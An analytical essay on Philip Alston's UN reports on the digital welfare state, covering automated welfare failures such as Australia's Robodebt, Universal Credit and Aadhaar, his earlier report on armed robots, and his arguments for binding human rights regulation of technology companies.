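# Philip Alston on the Digital Welfare State and the Human Rights Effects of AI

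## Who Philip Alston is and how he came to study welfare technology

Philip Alston is a law professor at New York University (NYU). In October 2019, as the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, he warned the UN General Assembly of a grave risk of "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". The warning appears in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), which is about what he calls the digital welfare state.

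Alston uses "digital welfare state" to mean social protection that governments increasingly run through digital data and technology. Social protection covers the public benefits and services that secure a minimum standard of living. He also calls it "welfare", without the contempt that word often carries. According to Alston, governments use the technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". The term therefore covers systems as different as India's fingerprint and iris database of more than 1.2 billion people, the website where British claimants apply for benefits, and software that tries to predict which children are at risk of abuse.

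### The techniques and the right at stake

Many of Alston's cases involve no machine learning. Automated decision-making means that software wholly or largely makes an official decision, and the software may be quite simple. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, is an example. In 2019 its "taper rate" was 63 per cent, so a claimant lost 63 pence of benefit for every extra pound of take-home pay above a set allowance. A program that fetches the month's earnings and calculates this deduction follows a fixed rule that somebody wrote beforehand. Anyone with the rule and the figures can redo the sum, and if the payment is wrong, the fault lies in the rule, the figures or the code.

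By contrast, developers build a learned model from records of past cases, such as claims that investigators found to be honest or fraudulent. A statistical procedure picks out the combinations of characteristics that went with fraud, and the model uses them to estimate how likely fraud is in a new claim. Nobody wrote the rule it applies, and that rule may be hard to put into words. Because the estimate describes people who resemble the claimant in the data, it can be accurate on average and still wrong about that claimant.

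Two uses of software recur throughout Alston's work. Data matching compares records that different bodies hold, such as tax and benefit files, to find inconsistencies. It needs no learned model, and a mismatch does not show which record is right or why they differ. The Australian debt-recovery scheme, which Alston cites for its very high error rates, used data matching. Risk scoring ranks people by a predicted likelihood, such as of fraud or long unemployment, inferred from data about others. Alston grants that scoring has many advantages, but he objects to deciding an individual's rights based on how a wider population has behaved. He uses "digital technologies", "algorithms" and "artificial intelligence" fairly interchangeably, so it helps to check which technique each case involved, because faulty calculations and faulty predictions need different remedies.

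Alston is most concerned with the right to social security, set out in article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty. This is the right to obtain and keep benefits, in cash or in kind, without discrimination. He argues that a government can keep this right in law but deny it in practice by making people claim benefits through technology they cannot use.

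### What a Special Rapporteur can do

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, to investigate and report. The post is unpaid. According to Northeastern Law's *Special procedures*, holders serve in a personal capacity for at most six years, with help from the UN human rights office and, if they are academics, sometimes from their universities. They write thematic studies, send governments letters about alleged violations, and visit countries. The Samoa Ombudsman (2022) notes that they can visit a country only if the state invites them.

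These experts cannot bind anyone, and governments need not even answer them. In 2024, the United Nations counted 665 letters from such experts to states and other bodies, and 349 replies to those letters. In his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), Alston recorded that the United States had made no substantive response to his study of targeted killings, published that June, and that Israel and Russia had ignored it.

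That was his first mandate, on extrajudicial executions, which he held from 2004 to 2010. Before it he had chaired the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights from 1991 to 1998, as Policy Forum's *Philip Alston* records; the committee supervises the treaty that contains the right to social security. The Council's president appointed him to the extreme poverty mandate in May 2014. He took it up in June and held it until 30 April 2020, making 11 official country visits and writing 12 thematic reports, by the count in CHRGJ's *UN Special Rapporteur on Extreme Poverty and Human Rights*. (CHRGJ is NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which Alston has co-chaired.)

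### Lethal robots in 2010

Alston's interest in machines that take over official decisions predates his work on poverty. The 2010 report contains a long chapter on armed robots. He complained that human rights organisations still regarded the subject as exotic while armies were already buying the equipment. The United States had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 and over 6,000 by 2008. Its unmanned ground vehicles increased from fewer than 100 in 2001 to nearly 4,400 in 2007.

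With the lethal systems then in use, a person still chose the target and fired, even if by remote control. But military planners expected to move people from "in the loop", where they make the decision, to "on the loop", where they watch a machine carry it out. They also expected response times of microseconds or less. South Korea had just begun testing a sentry gun on its northern border. Human commanders decided whether to shoot, but according to press accounts, the gun could fire on its own.

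Alston worried most about who would be responsible for wrongful deaths. When an operator fires by remote control, investigators can generally establish who must answer for the death. Without an operator, responsibility could lie with the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander, a soldier who could have stepped in, or the manufacturer. Some unmanned systems did not even keep the records needed to reconstruct an incident.

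He also doubted that a program could exercise the judgement the laws of war require. Soldiers in a city often struggle to tell a fighter from a civilian, and they must also judge whether force is necessary and proportionate as circumstances change by the minute. Alston saw no clear criteria for deciding whether a robot could do this. He did not consider human supervision a sufficient safeguard either, because he had found research in which operators' performance fell by half, on average, when they controlled two unmanned aircraft at once.

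The report presents the case for armed robots fairly. Robots do not panic or want revenge, do not need to shoot to save themselves, and can log what they do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that for such reasons they might make better ethical decisions in war than people. Alston replied that these advantages were hypothetical and that designers would not necessarily build them in.

Alston asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group would consider whether unmanned weapons should meet safety standards at least as high as those for comparable manned ones, what tests they should pass before deployment, and how to equip them with recorders so that investigators could assign blame. He suggested that the group might also consider the "fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be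 fully automated, but he did not call for a ban. Elsewhere in the report he urged human rights investigators to use satellite images and reports sent by mobile phone much more, so a general hostility to technology does not explain what he wrote nine years later.

### The United States, 2017

Alston came to study welfare technology through his work on poverty. According to NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia*, he said at an NYU event in October 2019 that his mandate let him study almost any topic, because poor people experience almost all human rights violations more strongly. Alston's (2018) *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* presents his findings from a visit to the United States in the first half of December 2017. The report is mostly about taxes, health care, voting and prisons, but near the start he observed that the effects of new technologies on the lives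 of the poor had received remarkably little attention, and that people in poverty are often a testing ground for practices that governments later apply more widely.

His main example was "coordinated entry", which Los Angeles, San Francisco and other places had introduced to match homeless people with housing. Applicants answer an intrusive survey and receive a vulnerability score. Alston accepted that the intentions were good and that the system might improve reliability. But he met people who felt they were trading privacy for housing. Many feared that the police could see their answers, and after talking to officials and experts, Alston thought this fear "may well be justified". Critics had called the scores random. He also cited an estimate that the system had cost Los Angeles, which lacked enough housing, about $11 million, excluding the cost of any housing.

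Alston was more divided about risk scores in criminal courts. Several jurisdictions were adopting them in place of money bail, which keeps poor defendants locked up and lets rich ones go, to decide who should stay in jail before trial. He welcomed the change but feared that the scores would repeat the biases of earlier human decisions, that vendors would keep their methods secret, and that technical design choices would obscure the political question of how much risk a society will accept.

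He also pressed officials for evidence of the welfare fraud that many of them complained about, but they gave him little that he found convincing. The 2015 error rate for food assistance, which covers much more than fraud, was 3.66 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for travel pay at the Department of Defense. The comparison matters because fraud detection is one of the main reasons governments give for digitising welfare.

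The United States has never accepted economic and social rights as full human rights, so Alston based this report mainly on civil and political rights. That may be why its passages on technology deal mostly with privacy and fair procedure. The right to social security became prominent only in his work on Britain.

### The United Kingdom, 2018

Alston toured the United Kingdom from 5 to 16 November 2018. *Visit to the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2019) includes a subsection on "Universal Credit and the digital welfare State". Universal Credit merged six benefits into one, and he thought this was sensible in principle. But it was also the first major British government service to be "digital by default", which in his view made some of the country's most vulnerable people the first subjects of a nationwide experiment.

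His figures came largely from the ministry responsible, the Department for Work and Pensions. In its 2018 survey, only 54 per cent of claimants had managed to apply online without help, yet 95 per cent of claims arrived online. There was a telephone line, but waits were long. Much of the help with using the website came from charities and from public libraries whose budgets the government's austerity policies had cut.

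Alston found that one system behind the website took earnings data that employers had sent to the tax authority and automatically calculated each month's payment. About 2 per cent of the millions of monthly transactions were wrong, and 50 civil servants worked full time to correct them. Some claimants waited weeks for the right amount even when they had written proof of the mistake. The department also used data matching to combat fraud and error, and had subsidised "risk-based verification", mostly from private vendors, which sorted claimants into low, medium and high risk and secretly subjected the high-risk group to closer scrutiny. Alston pointed out that people can hardly contest the decisions of a system they do not know exists.

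None of the report's 11 recommendations to the government deals with digital systems as such. They concern issues such as benefit levels, sanctions, local funding and the five-week wait for a first payment.

The UK Government replied on 30 May 2019 in *Comments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*. It regretted the report's "inflammatory language and overtly political tone" and rejected the claim that the reforms were deliberately punitive. It said that Universal Credit had replaced a failing system, that employment was at a record high, and that around 85 per cent of new claims were paid in full and on time. Its only sentence on access said that alternatives were available to people for whom online engagement was not appropriate. It did not address the earnings data, the data matching or the risk flags. The omission is partly Alston's doing, because ministers were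 answering his recommendations one by one and he had made none on those subjects.

The complaint about tone also has some basis. Alston had written that the department might seem to some observers to be designing a "digital and sanitized version" of the Victorian workhouse. He uses such language deliberately. At the NYU event, he said a report needs some lines that catch the attention of reporters and the public to have any impact in the media. His most quotable phrases therefore don't reliably indicate how strong his evidence is on a given point.

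### How the 2019 report was made

The General Assembly report built on both visits. Alston worked closely on it with Christiaan van Veen, who directed a project on digital welfare states and human rights at NYU. When Alston presented the report on 18 October 2019, he thanked van Veen as his "trusted adviser from the beginning" (*Statement by Philip Alston*, 2019). Alston and van Veen consulted digital rights groups, scholars and others at a Berlin meeting hosted by the Digital Freedom Fund in February 2019 and at a second meeting at Princeton University in April. A public call for contributions brought in about 60 submissions, covering 34 countries. They came from 22 governments and from civil society organisations, national human rights institutions, academics and private individuals.

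Alston also used court rulings, official audits, academic studies and a good deal of journalism. The evidence varies in quality. An auditor-general's count of wrong payments in Ontario is firm evidence, but a campaign group's account of a scheme it opposes, or a government's account of a scheme it runs, needs more checking. The evidence is also not a representative sample, because contributors chose to take part and claimants whose payments arrived on time had little reason to write to the UN. It can show that a certain failure happens, and that it happens in countries as different as Australia and India, but not how often digital welfare systems fail in general or whether the paper-based offices they replaced did better.

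Alston expected readers to call the report one-sided, and he conceded that it focused mainly on the risks. He justified this by saying that the benefits already had a great many "cheerleaders", while too few people urged sober reflection on the downsides. That is a fair reason to write a warning, but it doesn't establish how common the failures are.

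## How welfare systems use automation and where it fails

Alston identifies six uses of technology in the digital welfare state, which roughly follow the course of a claim. Welfare agencies use it to verify a claimant's identity, determine whether she qualifies, calculate her payment, check her records for fraud, and estimate how much help or scrutiny she needs. Throughout the claim, she deals with the welfare office mostly through a website.

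### Proving identity

Many poor people struggle to prove their identity when they apply for welfare because they have no papers. By Alston's figures, 502 million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 357 million in South Asia lack official identification. The World Bank and other donors promote digital identity systems as the remedy. These systems should also make it harder for one person to claim the same benefit twice.

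India's Aadhaar, which began in 2009, is the largest biometric system of this kind. At enrolment it records a person's basic details, photograph, fingerprints and irises, and issues a 12-digit number. When the person later claims a benefit or subsidy, the system compares her with the stored record. The check establishes only her identity, so a failed match can cut off someone who is entitled to the benefit. People who have spent their lives in manual labour are especially at risk because, as Alston points out, scanners often cannot read their fingerprints.

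The Indian government launched Aadhaar without a legal framework, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2018, with some caveats. The court held that making sure benefits reach the right people is a legitimate aim and that registering biometric data intrudes only minimally on privacy. It treated Aadhaar as a tool for delivering social rights, whereas critics say the system also obstructs them. Alston's evidence for the critics' view is thin. He cites a submission from a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi that lists barriers to social rights among Aadhaar's harms. He explains how exclusion can happen, but he gives no count of the people Aadhaar has turned away, so his account doesn't establish how common exclusion is.

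In 2019 Kenya's government told everyone over the age of six to register biometric data to use public services. The country's High Court let registration continue only if it was voluntary and benefits did not depend on it. Even so, the government was reportedly threatening to withdraw benefits from people who had not registered.

### Deciding who qualifies

Eligibility software applies a programme's rules to a household's circumstances and returns a decision. Ontario automated this step in 2014 with its Social Assistance Management System, built on an off-the-shelf IBM package that welfare programmes in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States also used. A year later the province's Auditor-General reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about C$140 million. That averages nearly C$124,000 per case, so each case was probably a fault that affected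 many payments, not one family's claim. By late 2015 the province had spent C$290 million on the system.

According to research that Alston cites, some caseworkers resorted to subterfuge to make the software treat people fairly. A caseworker who does this is still exercising judgement, but neither the claimant nor an auditor can easily see it. Staff also had more work, and they found the system's decisions very hard to understand.

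It is less clear how long the faults lasted. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, had difficulty finding the same problem in later Auditor-General reports and asked whether Ontario had fixed the errors after an experimental phase. Its absence from later audits is weak evidence of a fix, since auditors move on to other subjects. But the 2015 figures come from the system's first year or so, and they should not be treated as typical of automated eligibility decisions.

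### Calculating the payment

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover overpayments from people who had earned more than they told Centrelink, the benefits agency. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded the money back if they could not.

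In a simplified example with invented rates, someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. While out of work, she correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging wrongly assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of A$900, or A$450, leaving A$50. She received A$500, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight she was out of work. Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$5,850, though she owes nothing. The fortnights she worked do not offset the debt, because she reported more than the average in those fortnights and received no benefit.

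Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the later public inquiry and found that almost no recipients who worked had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year, as in the example.

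Australia's Robodebt scheme asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Some debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips from years before. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money she said he did not owe.

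The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". But the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the inquiry's report also quotes Alston's 2019 warning about the digital welfare state.

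In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and the judge was more inclined to see a "stuff-up" than a conspiracy. But in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the proposal for ministers, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and cleared it. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme was approved. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial.

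The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it also paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the settlement. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would make the average payment about A$3,800. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

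Britain's Universal Credit had a smaller calculation fault, also related to timing. The system counts the earnings that arrive in each monthly assessment period. If payday fell when the banks were closed, an employer might pay early, and two salaries could then arrive in one period and none in the next. A claimant who earns £1,000 a month and may keep the first £300 before the 63 per cent deduction applies (again, simplified figures) normally loses £441 of benefit each month, or £882 over two months. If both salaries fall in the same period, she gets the £300 allowance only once and loses £1,071, provided her benefit is at least that large, so she is £189 worse off although her pay has not changed.

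Kingsbury (2022), in *Human Rights in a Use Case World*, describes the court case that Danielle Johnson and other claimants brought against the government. The government's lawyer admitted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy, but an official testified that an automatic correction would require a version of the calculator "essentially rebuilt from scratch". In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the government could legitimately want simple inputs for millions of automated payments. But it ruled that no reasonable minister could have decided to leave this problem alone, and that such a large system must be capable of adjustment.

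### Looking for fraud

Fraud detection relies heavily on data matching, with risk scoring sometimes added to choose whom to investigate. Alston accepts that fraud and error can involve very large sums, but he argues that governments frequently overstate the problem and give it far too much attention. He bases this on his country visits and on cases such as SyRI, the Dutch system for flagging possible fraud, but he gives no fraud rate for any country in making this claim. The error rate he cites earlier for American food assistance covers one programme in one year and can serve only as an upper limit on fraud.

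Robodebt shows why government figures for detected overpayments should be treated with caution. Its A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts appeared to show widespread overpayment until people examined how the debts were calculated. The data matching also found some real debts. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that officials had calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and the Federal Court of Australia thought their claims would probably fail.

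Even a real overpayment isn't necessarily fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. According to a Dutch submission Alston cites, supposed fraud often results from confusion, complicated rules and people's inability to correct mistakes. Agencies with more data will find more of these mistakes. Because digital records can last indefinitely, an agency can hold an old inconsistency against someone long after they have lost the papers that would explain it.

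### Scoring risk and need

An employment service can score a new applicant by how long past jobseekers took to find work. If 30 out of 100 people with a certain age, education and work history found a job within six months, the model gives everyone with that profile a 30 per cent chance. If the service then puts them all in a "low prospects" group, it will misjudge the 30 in every 100 who would have found work in that time, and staff cannot tell from the score who those people are.

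In 2019 Alston reported that an Austrian system was sorting unemployed people into categories to decide what support job centres would give them. His source was a submission from epicenter.works, a digital rights group, and he does not say how accurate the categories were. A Polish court had ruled a similar scheme unconstitutional in June 2018.

The service must still decide how to use the score. One government might give extra training to people with poor prospects because they need it most, while another might withhold training because it expects little return. Withholding training can help make the prediction come true. Alston repeats the concerns about secrecy and inherited bias that he had raised about risk scores in American courts. He also cites researchers at Cardiff University, who argue that attaching risk to individuals draws attention away from shared causes such as poverty and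 racism. These objections also apply to child protection, where agencies in Denmark, New Zealand, Britain and the United States had tried predictive models. But missing a child in danger is also a very serious error, so dropping the model is not necessarily safer.

### Communicating with claimants

The last of the six uses is communication between claimants and the welfare system. Claimants submit applications, documents and regular reports on their search for work, and the system sends back requests, decisions and warnings. Even if the other five uses work correctly, someone entitled to a benefit may lose it because she cannot complete a form or does not see a message.

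In 2018 Sweden's employment service had to withdraw a complex digital system for dealing with jobseekers because as many as 15 per cent of its decisions were probably wrong. Alston's source, the research group AlgorithmWatch, reported that the fault had stopped payments for up to 70,000 people. Alston uses the case to warn that once an agency has moved all its contact with claimants online, it is tempted to automate the decisions too.

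Alston takes his figures for Britain from a 2019 survey by Lloyds Bank. About 11.9 million people, or 22 per cent of the population, lacked the digital skills they needed for daily life. He says that an additional 19 per cent could not turn on a device or open an application, for example. "Additional" is doubtful, since anyone who cannot turn on a device should already be among the 22 per cent. Another 4.1 million adults stayed offline because they thought the internet was unsafe. Almost half of them came from low-income households, and almost half were under 60, so the problem will not simply disappear as older people die.

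Even skilled computer users can have trouble with an online benefits system. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, told Alston that the Universal Credit website could obscure the legal decisions behind a payment, which makes them harder to appeal.

### Faulty software and faulty rules

Some of these failures look like ordinary software faults, which programmers can usually correct once someone finds them. Ontario's wrong payments were probably faults of this kind, and Sweden's wrong decisions may have been too. Robodebt's software averaged incomes as officials intended, but the law did not allow this method, so more careful programming would not have prevented the false debts.

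There is also evidence from Australia that unlawful rules can cause harm for decades without a scheme like Robodebt. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes "income apportionment", a separate method of assigning people's pay to benefit periods. This method led to A$4.31 billion in unlawful debts, affecting almost three million people. The debts were 19 years old on average, so many must predate Robodebt. They were small, with a median of A$330.

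Automation still contributed to the harm Robodebt caused. The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor, in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An official who looked at a single file might have noticed that a person had no job for half the year. The program applied the average to everyone, and recipients had to find the mistakes themselves.

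The Ombudsman examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, which became unlawful because nobody changed it when the law changed. The framework, which Alston had criticised for its rigidity, enforces the tasks that Australian jobseekers must complete to keep their benefits. People who miss appointments or job searches without a valid reason collect demerits. Once they have enough demerits, they lose one week's payment for the first penalty, two weeks' for the second, and the benefit itself for the third. Until 2022, the law required cancellation at the third penalty unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then let officials decide whether to cancel, which meant they had to consider the person's circumstances first.

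The software kept cancelling payments automatically under a rule that no longer existed. It cancelled payments to 964 people before the employment department stopped these cancellations in July 2024, and another 45 people lost their payments automatically after that. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had consulted too little while drafting the law, including with its own operational staff, and that quality checks had missed the error.

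These causes call for different safeguards. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the averaging rule would have helped with Robodebt, since anyone could have tested it by hand. The jobseekers' system also needed someone to compare its program with the law each time the law changed. The 2022 act required the department (DEWR) to adopt a framework of digital protections, but it had not done so when the Ombudsman reported three years later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026. On 26 October, with the draft still not final, it resumed two of the suspended parts of the system, one of which cancels payments.

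## Why Alston blames political choices and unregulated companies

Better checks on rules and code could have caught several of these failures. Alston thinks the trouble usually starts earlier, with what a government wants from the software and whom it pays to build it. His argument in the 2019 report runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments often digitise welfare while they cut budgets, narrow eligibility, add intrusive conditions and toughen sanctions.
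2. They present the new systems as neutral and scientific, which shields these choices from debate.
3. The systems make claimants answer to the state, although the state should answer to them.
4. Claimants are too poor and powerless to refuse terms that better-off people would never accept.
5. Private companies design and run much of the machinery, and governments do not hold them to human rights law.

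He concludes that governments must regulate the companies and change what digital welfare is for, or it will undermine the rights it should serve.

In the report, Alston wrote that deep cuts had often "accompanied" digitisation. A week later, he told the General Assembly's human rights committee that governments had very often used digitisation to promote such cuts. The second claim is harder to establish, because governments can cut benefits without digitising and Alston does not compare countries that digitised with countries that did not.

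On Britain, the case he knew best, Alston (2018) argued in *Statement on Visit to the United Kingdom* that the benefit reforms were driven mainly by a wish for "radical social re-engineering" rather than a need to save money. He thought much of the advertised saving had only shifted costs to families, councils, hospitals and the police. But he also wrote that the government had "made no secret" of wanting people to rely less on the state, which weakens the idea that technology served as a disguise, at least for the broad aims of the British reforms.

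Some of the harshest features of Universal Credit also had little to do with computers. Alston believed that ministers kept the five-week wait for a first payment to save money, improve cash flow and make clear that life on benefits should involve hardship. He also cited statistics in which 31 per cent of sanctions on unemployed people lasted more than three months. A paper-based office could have imposed the same wait and sanctions. These examples support his view that political choices cause much of the harm, but they also suggest that technology plays a smaller part than the phrase "digital welfare dystopia" implies.

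The technology matters more to how governments make and enforce such choices. Alston had heard of ministers, in countries he does not name, who went digital without consulting anyone, and of officials who did so without any real policy discussion because they considered it an administrative matter. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital rights are all human rights, not just civil and political* quotes a line from his British visit in which he described the postwar welfare state as disappearing "behind a webpage and an algorithm".

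His point about accountability is also one of degree. Means-tested benefits require applicants to show that they qualify, and for decades they did so on paper forms. Alston argues that digital systems go further in treating people as applicants who must prove, often electronically, that they deserve help, when they should be treated as people with a right to it. Robodebt fits this description well, because people had to disprove debts that the agency had never established.

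### Dignity and privacy

South Africa's social grants show the problems that can arise when a government hires a private company to deliver benefits. About a third of the population receives these grants, which support children, pensioners and people with disabilities. In 2012 the social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services, a subsidiary of Net1, to pay them. The company collected recipients' fingerprints and, at first, voice recordings, and gave them debit cards linked to bank accounts. A long controversy followed over the tender, the company's fees, deductions from people's grants and the handling of their data.

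A welfare agency should want recipients to get the whole grant, while a contractor may also profit from fees and from selling them financial products. Alston treats this as a conflict between public and private interests, although he gives no total for the deductions. The agency switched to the publicly run Post Office in 2018, but this raised new doubts about whether people could get their money.

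Welfare payment cards in Australia and New Zealand caused another kind of harm: if a card is recognisable, other shoppers can see that the customer is on benefits. Users reported embarrassment and shame, and Alston says the problem is worse in communities with a long history of exclusion. The card can also let the authorities and private companies monitor how people use their money. Researchers at Cardiff University told him that civil society groups heard more worry about stigma and feeling targeted than about privacy itself.

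Alston also worries about rigid rules. Someone may miss an appointment because a relative suddenly needs care, or a parent may be unable to leave a child at day care because a digital identity card has stopped working. A caseworker can make an exception on the spot, but software can do so only if its designers provided for one or let staff overrule it.

Alston's privacy argument is mostly about what governments might do later. According to NYU Law, Kenya's 2019 law allowed its identity system to collect hand and earlobe geometry, voice waves and DNA as well as fingerprints and iris scans. DNA seems unnecessary for paying benefits. Governments often promise to keep such data in separate databases, but Alston considers the promise largely illusory because a new government or an emergency could end the separation. Hackers could also break into the databases. He can't prove this prediction with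 past cases, but it deserves weight because people cannot replace their fingerprints after a leak.

### Four arguments against regulation

In September 2019 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly about round-the-clock surveillance and computer decisions that people struggle to appeal. Alston remarked that these warnings applied to Britain itself, including its Universal Credit benefits system. Johnson had also said that new technology must reflect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Alston replied that governments had never regulated technology companies as if human rights were at stake, and had left the sector a virtually "human rights-free zone". He set out four arguments that companies and their political supporters use to keep it that way.

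One argument against regulating technology companies is that innovation needs freedom. Alston cites Facebook's early motto, "move fast and break things", and objects that this approach lets a few powerful executives decide where society is going, in place of governments and legislatures. That is a good objection about who should decide, but it doesn't show how much innovation regulation would prevent. He says only that no empirical evidence shows regulation and innovation to be fundamentally incompatible, so regulation could still reduce innovation somewhat. His case is stronger for welfare than for most products, since claimants have little to fall back on when a system fails. British ministers called their approach to Universal Credit "test and learn", and Alston pointed out that later improvements didn't help people who had already fallen into debt or lost their homes.

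Companies also argue that there are no universal values to regulate by. Alston quotes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who asked how the world could agree on ethics for computers when it cannot agree on philosophical issues for people. Alston answers that governments have accepted binding human rights obligations and that courts have spent more than half a century interpreting them. This is convincing as a point of law, but agreement is weakest where he most needs it, because the United States, home to Microsoft and Facebook, has signed but never ratified the treaty that contains the right to social security. Agreement on a right also doesn't settle how it applies. India's Supreme Court, for example, weighed privacy against social security and upheld Aadhaar.

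Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican leader in the US House of Representatives, argued that government is too slow and clumsy to keep up with technology. Alston replies that one could say the same of finance, aviation or pharmaceuticals, yet governments regulate all of these. The comparison is persuasive, but those industries have specialist regulators with technical staff, which shows how much work regulating technology would take. Elsewhere in the report, Alston cites the political scientist Helen Margetts's observation that British government technology projects always seem to arrive late, perform badly and exceed their budgets. A state that buys software badly may still regulate it well, but Alston does not discuss where it would find the expertise.

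The last argument is that the free market regulates best. Alston replies that the biggest companies suppress competition and that their recent scandals prove the need for public accountability. A simpler answer for welfare is that the government chooses the supplier, and a claimant who gets bad service cannot take her claim to a rival welfare office. Competition among suppliers can also fail. Kingsbury describes a British attempt to create a market in online identity checks for government services, which shrank to two suppliers, one of which used the other's system.

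The welfare contractors Alston names include IBM in Ontario, Net1 and Mastercard in South Africa, and Indue and Visa in Australian trials of cashless debit cards, but not Facebook. He told the UN committee that companies often drive the adoption of digital welfare systems, from selling the idea to distributing the money. But his report describes a serious lack of information about companies' role in proposing, developing and running these systems, which he blames on confidentiality clauses, intellectual property claims and weak freedom of information laws. His claim that companies often drive adoption is plausible, though this lack of information leaves the evidence for it incomplete. New duties on companies would not have prevented Robodebt, because the unlawful method came from the government.

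### Why he prefers law to ethics codes

By 2019 IBM, Google, Microsoft and many other organisations had published ethical principles for AI. Most of these codes mentioned human rights, but Alston found they left out the substance of human rights law. Their terms were so open-ended that companies could interpret them to suit themselves. The codes rarely mentioned that principles can conflict, and they gave injured people no way to hold anyone accountable.

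He had made a similar point about government in Britain in 2018. In a passage that Kingsbury quotes, he welcomed the new public bodies on data and AI but objected to their heavy focus on ethics. He said that concepts such as fairness have no agreed definition, "unlike human rights which are law". In a 2019 lecture at the University of Zurich (UZH), "Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Human Rights?", he likewise recommended human rights as a suitable framework for regulating AI in general, according to the UZH Digital Society Initiative's *UZH Digital Forum*. In a UN press release that Scoop (2019) carried, he called for "hard law", meaning binding rules.

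Alston overstates the contrast in definitions. Human rights lawyers also argue about what "dignity" requires or when an intrusion is "proportionate". Law adds a court that can settle the argument and order a government to comply. His case is therefore stronger as an argument about enforcement than about clarity.

*Why Ethics Cannot be Replaced by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (Canca, 2019) calls replacing ethics with the Declaration a shortcut that does not solve the problem. Fraud detection shows why some ethical judgement is still needed. The right to social security prohibits cutting people off arbitrarily, but it does not determine how many honest claimants an agency may investigate to find one dishonest one. Somebody must decide that, and a human rights court would usually review the decision only after the system was running.

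### What he proposes

The first remedy is to give every system a legal basis before it starts. Alston compared governments to the Queen in *Alice in Wonderland*, with the rule "digital system first, law later". Passing a law also gives legislators and the public a chance to object. One of his examples is Ireland's Public Services Card, because the legality of some of its uses was disputed.

Alston wants governments to be open about how the systems work so that the public can evaluate the policies hidden in the algorithms. Digital Watch's *UN Rapporteur on poverty and human rights calls for more transparency* reports that he had already called for more public knowledge of automated systems during his British visit. He also asks for close scrutiny of how agencies create, audit and maintain their data, because he expects biased data to produce biased decisions.

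Claimants should always have a genuine non-digital option. Alston warns that "digital by choice" usually turns into digital only. To show who would suffer, he cites American figures that 27 per cent of people, and 44 per cent of those with incomes below $30,000, did not use high-speed internet at home. He also wants governments to teach digital skills and provide access to equipment. Keeping offices and telephone lines open reduces the savings from going digital, but Kingsbury finds that digital services tend to supplement the old offices anyway, because no country has got everyone online.

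The people who will use a system should help design and evaluate it. Developers often assume that claimants can upload official documents or have a credit history, and a few conversations with claimants could correct these assumptions.

Alston wants companies to have a legal duty to respect international human rights standards. He calls this the starting point, but he does not say which body would enforce it or what penalties would apply.

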